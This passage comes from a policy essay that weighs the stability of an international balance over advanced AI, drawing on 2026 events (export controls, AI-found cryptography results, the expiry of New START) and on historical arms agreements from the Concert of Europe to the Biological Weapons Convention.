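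Players can also act as the rivals. In Intelligence Rising, which takes four to five hours, usually four teams represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes turn to military action when they see themselves falling behind. The game can show little about how often real governments would do this, because players lose nothing by starting a war.

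CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which a bipartisan group played Washington and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces holding an exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. American intelligence had found signs of coming cyberattacks on the transport networks the United States would need for mobilisation. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten possible targets, including ports, airports and freight railways.

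Every delay or doubt in Washington's decision helped the attacker, which only had to keep American forces from arriving in time, not defeat them. A state bidding for superintelligence could use the same method, though the scenario doesn't involve such a bid. Small disruptions and misleading evidence would lengthen its rivals' detection and decision times, which would help it as much as finishing sooner. In the opening example, a government with nine months to respond would be too late if such tricks added a little over 150 days.

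### The export controls of June 2026

Two events in 2026 give some idea of how governments react to a real jump in capability. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

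So a government can act against an AI developer within days, without a new law. The case is poor evidence that a government would detect a bid for dominance, because Anthropic had already released the models. Anthropic is also within the US government's jurisdiction, whereas Washington has no administrative procedure for withdrawing a Chinese model from Chinese laboratories. Even when customers can't reach a model, its developer may still be using it for its own research.

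The rules that came with this intervention could make detection harder for other countries. An executive order that June called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A rival that learns of a model only on its release date would begin responding up to a month late, which is most of a six-week breakout. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Foreign governments therefore can't easily tell whether US officials spend that month testing a model's safety or using the model for other purposes.

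### The cryptography findings of November and December 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. On 3 December NIST, the American standards agency, said it had assessed the findings and remained confident in its standards. Three days is very fast for a government body, and NIST could respond that quickly because Anthropic had published the results with computer-checked proofs.

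Other discoveries that week were harder to judge from outside. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed unpublished findings about encryption now in use. American officials urged a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

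Washington learned of these weaknesses because the companies told it. Beijing and Moscow know only that something exists, and they can't rule out that an American agency can now read some of their messages. From abroad, secrecy meant to keep a dangerous method from criminals looks the same as secrecy meant to protect a new weapon. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that same month, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If so, the advantage may be short, but a rival wouldn't know how long it would last.

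The natural response is for a government to replace its encryption, which threatens nobody. A false alarm would waste money but not start a war, so the government can act on weak evidence. But large organisations need years to replace the encryption in all their systems, while someone who already had a working attack could start reading messages the same day, including any they had recorded years before.

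## What earlier balances and arms agreements show

Great powers have often tried to preserve an arrangement while some of them grew stronger and others declined. Four attempts are especially useful here. Europe's monarchies managed the continent together after 1815, and five navies limited their battleships in 1922. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear arms, and dozens of governments signed a ban on biological weapons.

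### Consultation in Europe after 1815

After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia wanted to prevent another attempt to dominate Europe. Their arrangement, the Concert of Europe, had no staff and hardly any written procedure. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) describes it as an agreement among leading statesmen to follow a few rules. The great powers gave themselves a special status, promised not to change borders without consulting one another, and met when trouble arose. They also favoured conservative monarchies over revolutionary governments, a rule that eventually divided them.

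Britain was the richest power and Russia had the most potential, but each of the powers had a sphere of influence roughly in proportion to its military strength. As in Powell's model, none had much to gain by fighting, because each already held about what it could have taken. They readmitted France in 1818, three years after Waterloo, because they thought a satisfied France would be less dangerous than a humiliated one.

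In the nineteenth century, Europe's great powers watched one another through their ambassadors and at conferences and congresses, of which Lascurettes counts 26 between 1814 and 1913. They carried out no inspections. This was enough to keep Europe stable for almost four decades. Borders barely changed between 1815 and 1853, and no European state disappeared before 1859. When Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, a conference in London settled the matter without a war between great powers. Some peoples suffered for this stability, though. In 1821 Austria invaded Naples to remove a constitution that its conservative allies disliked.

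The revolutions of 1848 were a larger shock, and they came from inside the powers. They drove out the last of the Concert's founders, and the new leaders had to pay more attention to the public, which had little patience for concessions to foreign autocrats. Five years later, a dispute over the Ottoman Empire grew into the Crimean War. Britain and France defeated Russia, which bitterly resented the peace they imposed. This resembles what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, because the governments' intentions changed before their relative strength did.

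Lascurettes considers the Concert of Europe effectively over by 1856. Harald Mueller, in *The Concert of Europe*, says it worked for a century and credits it with a second long peace among the great powers, from 1871 to 1914. The shorter estimate seems better, because conferences after 1856 did not stop Prussia from fighting Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

Lascurettes thinks the Concert's looseness helped it survive. If Prussia had held a formal veto, its claim to Saxony could have wrecked the first congress. Instead, the others pressed Prussia until it gave way. AI agreements that need every major power's signature on each new rule could be blocked in the way the congress might have been. But a loose arrangement also has nothing to hold it together when the powers stop wanting to agree.

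### The crisis of July 1914

By 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary were firmly allied, as were France and Russia. In its understandings with France and Russia, Britain had promised only consultation and diplomatic support, as International School History's *World War One* explains, so nobody could be sure whether Britain would fight.

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, which declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia mobilised to protect Serbia. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia's army was ready, so each day of talks made the plan less likely to work. By 4 August, all five great powers were at war.

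In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Kenneth Waltz (1988) explains why a local quarrel in 1914 spread so far. The members of each alliance were roughly equal, so none could safely lose a partner. If Austria-Hungary collapsed, Germany would be alone in the middle of Europe, and if Germany defeated France, Russia would be next. The partner most willing to take risks therefore set the policy of its whole alliance.

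In July 1914 the powers could still have consulted one another, as they had a year earlier when a conference of ambassadors in London ended the First Balkan War. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed that four powers mediate again. Germany's ambassador in London liked the idea, but the German chancellor never seriously considered it and the Kaiser rejected it, according to The National Archives' *Sir Edward Grey's doomed quest*. A European war was not inevitable, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Some statesmen sought mediation to the end, while others wanted a local war and accepted the risk that it would spread.

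The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing have announced could fail in the same way. It can help the two governments avoid a war only if both already want to avoid one. It would also help to agree in advance that nobody's plans will depend on moving first.

### Two poles or many

Waltz concluded from such cases that a balance between two great powers is more stable than one among several. With two, each knows who threatens it and that nobody else will deal with the threat. Each can also restrain its allies, because it doesn't need them to survive. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States put heavy financial pressure on Britain at little risk to itself. Germany could not have treated Austria-Hungary that way in 1914, because it needed the alliance.

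Deutsch and Singer drew the opposite conclusion. With more powers, an enemy in one dispute may be an ally in the next, so lasting hatred is less likely. Each power must also divide its attention among its rivals. If it does so equally, each of four rivals gets only a quarter of the attention that a single rival would, which may be too little to sustain an arms race. Waltz thought that divided attention would instead cause fatal miscalculations. Deutsch and Singer did not expect even a system of many powers to last forever, but they hoped it would allow time to find something more dependable.

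Wayman points out in *Bipolarity and War* (1984) that the two sides were partly talking about different things. One is the number of strong powers, and the other is how tightly they cluster into blocs. Wayman measured both for the major powers from 1815 to 1965 and found them almost unrelated.

Wayman counted power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. About three-quarters of the wars that began in bipolar years were small. When power was spread more widely, about three-quarters were large, including both world wars. But wars were not more frequent in those years, which made up 34 per cent of the period and produced 27 per cent of its wars. In the twentieth century, a shift towards two tight blocs tended to come before more war, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but in the nineteenth century it tended to come before less.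 Wayman called the analysis preliminary, and the two world wars weigh heavily in so small a sample.

Europe in 1914 had the worst combination, with power spread among several states that were divided into two camps. AI today looks different because the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to the figures Segal gives, so power is bipolar by Wayman's kind of measure.

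Waltz argued that two great powers keep the peace better than several, but his case depends on conditions that AI may not meet. He thought it helped that the United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded, whereas the United States and China trade heavily and are in dispute over Taiwan. He also considered overreaction the typical mistake of two powers, and a fairly mild one, because at worst it wastes money on arms and leads to limited wars. But a state that overreacts to a rival's AI project could launch a preventive strike on a nuclear power. Waltz also gave nuclear weapons much of the credit for the long peace after 1945. Because they appeared at almost the same time as the two-power world, we can't tell from the Cold War how well two powers would have kept the peace without them.

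### Battleships by the ton

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was meant to stop a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the measure of naval power. Its text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set a tonnage limit for each navy.

| Power | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
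| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan accepted a capital ship tonnage limit of 60 per cent of the American one. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, making it less of a threat in the Pacific. Geography also helped Japan. If the United States kept a third of its capital ships in the Atlantic, it would have 350,000 tons left to face Japan's 315,000. The treaty protected this advantage by banning new bases and fortifications on most of the Pacific islands that the two countries and Britain held.

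The treaty had no inspectors. The five governments told one another the names, dimensions and building dates of their new ships. This worked fairly well because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, but a ship's weight is easier to disguise. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went to Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and the British found that it was well over the weight limit.

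A bigger problem was that the treaty did not limit how many smaller warships a navy could have. A ship of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches did not count as a capital ship, and the navies soon began building cruisers right up to both limits. A conference in 1927 failed to stop them. Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on ceilings for these ships until 1930, in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which also postponed most new capital ships until after 1936.

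The 1922 treaty even helped create the large aircraft carrier, the weapon that replaced the battleship. It allowed each power to convert two hulls into carriers that it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan's two conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Many Japanese officers had always thought 70 per cent of the American figure was the least they could safely accept, and the 1930 treaty made them angrier. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through. Japan then invaded Manchuria, and its industry recovered from the Depression much sooner than America's. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits ended on the last day of 1936. Less than a year later, it began building *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, well over the treaty's limit of 35,000.

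The naval ratios held for about thirteen years, until one party became stronger and more ambitious. The notice period still did some good, because the other navies knew when the limits would end. In an AI agreement, notice would help only if the departing power kept to the limits in the meantime, inspectors could confirm this, and the notice period was longer than a breakout would take (a month's notice would be almost worthless if a breakout took six weeks).

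### Missile defences, satellites and inspectors

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, MAIM's model for keeping rivals vulnerable, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, and from 1974 only one. Each side monitored the other with spy satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and a standing commission dealt with complaints. As in the 1920s, competition shifted to what the negotiators had not limited. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile.

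The treaty also survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied breaking the treaty for six years before admitting the violation and agreeing to tear the radar down. Washington could spend years arguing because one radar could not protect the Soviet Union from thousands of warheads. Slow enforcement is enough when the violation is small and the margin of safety is large, but a secret AI project might leave other powers only months to respond.

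A change in relative power, not cheating, ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had less reason to fear Moscow's response and more interest in defending itself against small missile forces such as North Korea's. It gave notice in December 2001 and left six months later. Russia abandoned the START II arms treaty the next day. In 2018, about sixteen years after the American withdrawal, Russia publicly presented new weapons designed to get past American defences.

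Later agreements added inspections of what satellites could not see. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases and factories. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed 18 inspections a year and capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Reaching this point took the two governments decades. They first checked things they could count from space, and agreed to intrusive visits only when their relations had improved. Supporters of AI inspection hope to make the same progress in a few years.

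### The false alarm of September 1983

The United States and the Soviet Union also set up ways to handle emergencies during the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the following year the two countries set up a direct line. They later agreed to report accidents involving nuclear weapons and to follow rules for warships that met at sea.

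None of these channels helped on 26 September 1983. Sunlight on high clouds triggered a false warning from Soviet satellites that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He distrusted the new system and reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction.

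Petrov had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and the signal did not fit it. An analyst watching a rival's data centres has no clear idea of what an AI breakout would look like, because nobody has seen one. Soviet leaders could also wait for proof, because much of their arsenal would survive a first strike. A government that relies on sabotage may not be able to wait.

### After New START

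New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on schedule on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia had suspended its participation while promising to respect the limits. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast released two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) noted that the two countries had no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. They also mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

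President Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wanted a better deal that included China, and six months after the limits expired the two sides were not talking. In July a Russian envoy said the United States was ready to return stored warheads to its missiles and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons, but was not yet talking about a larger arsenal. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reported these remarks for Russian state media, so they give only one side's account.

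*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports a Kremlin spokesman's complaint in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday". *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), another article from Russian state media, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November that they should reduce nuclear risks and that nobody can win a nuclear war. They agreed on this only as a principle, without numerical limits or inspections.

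China's rise strained an arms agreement that covered only two other powers. Washington did not want limits that left China free to expand its arsenal, and Beijing, whose arsenal was much smaller, had little reason to accept limits. A treaty between the two leading AI powers could face the same difficulty when a third catches up. Nuclear arsenals grow slowly, so a gap of ten months between agreements may do little harm, but several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

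### Twenty years of cheating on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year but couldn't prove it. Outside scientists couldn't map where the victims had been until the 1990s, when they found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind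 of the plant. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Insiders were very slow to reveal the Soviet biological weapons programme. The first senior scientist to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, about fifteen years after Biopreparat began. If the programme employed 30,000 people on average, they had done about 450,000 person-years of work before a senior insider told a foreign government. A secret AI project would need far fewer people, so fewer could reveal it. A treaty also has to work in closed societies, where insiders might be less likely to talk than in open ones.

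This enormous violation never upset the balance between the superpowers, because biological weapons could not disarm the American nuclear force. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear ones. Its security did not depend on Soviet honesty. An AI treaty without inspection would be much more dangerous if a successful cheater could dominate the other parties. If Fearon is right that AI won't defeat nuclear deterrents, countries could survive some cheating, which is a good reason to keep those deterrents secure while inspection is weak.

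### What carries over to AI

The lesson that applies most easily to AI is that parties limited in one capability build up the nearest substitute. Navies that could not build more battleships built cruisers instead, and when the superpowers agreed not to add missile launchers, they added warheads. Developers facing a cap on training runs would likewise put more effort into algorithms, data and the computing a model uses after training. Negotiators can prepare for this by limiting the nearest substitutes from the start and meeting often to extend the limits to new ones.

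AI powers that signed an arms agreement would have to meet much more often than the parties to earlier ones. The Washington Naval Treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider new technology. If the efficiency of training AI improves threefold a year, it improves about 6,600-fold in eight years, so by then a cap on compute would no longer restrain much.

AI models can be copied, which makes disarmament harder to prove. The naval treaty gave the owner of a ship due to be scrapped six months to remove its guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Anyone could see the result, but deleting a model leaves no visible proof that every copy is gone. Only the hardware can be inspected the way a battleship could, which is why most plans for AI treaties begin with chips.

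Waltz also called nuclear weapons absolute and older weapons relative. Once a country can destroy an attacker after being hit, more warheads add little to its security, and even a chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Two rivals can therefore stop at different numbers of warheads and both feel safe. AI seems closer to the older kind of weapon. How good a cyberdefence is depends on the attacks it faces, so there is no obvious level at which a government has enough. The more of an AI power's safety comes from a nuclear arsenal or physical defences, the less it has to worry about keeping level with its rivals.

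Governments owned the battleships and missiles they gave up, but companies own most of the world's AI computing. In RAND's 2025 collection on the race to AGI, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and firms that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, such as through watermarks or special hardware. Firms would have a commercial reason to join because members could sell to governments, while outsiders might lose access to markets.

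The idea deals well with the companies, which had no real equivalent in the earlier agreements. It deals less well with a breakout, because a company could automate AI research on ordinary civilian chips and cross the most dangerous threshold without building anything that looks military.

Two other contributors to the collection disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be steadier. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself causes disasters, because competitors cut corners on safety. The Cold War supports Kreps's concern about uncertainty, but not her case for speed. Satellites helped calm both sides by showing each what the other had, and this did not require a faster race.

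### A small sample and some luck

Four cases are too few to give reliable odds. They are also not independent, since the statesmen of 1919 and 1945 had studied the Concert and the nuclear negotiators knew about the naval treaties. Historians may also disagree about what counts as success, as they do about the Concert.

From 1949 to 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and never fought a nuclear war. The balance between them could still have been quite dangerous, because they may have been lucky. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, they would have had a 67 per cent chance of avoiding one for those forty years. At 2 per cent a year the chance would have been 45 per cent, and at 5 per cent it would have been 13 per cent.

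Suppose someone in 1949 thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent. Forty years of peace should have raised their confidence in the lower figure from 50 per cent to only about 68 per cent. The near misses are evidence for the higher figure. In 1979 an American command centre mistook a training exercise for a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. If one of these incidents had led to nuclear war, few historians might have survived to record how unstable the balance had been.
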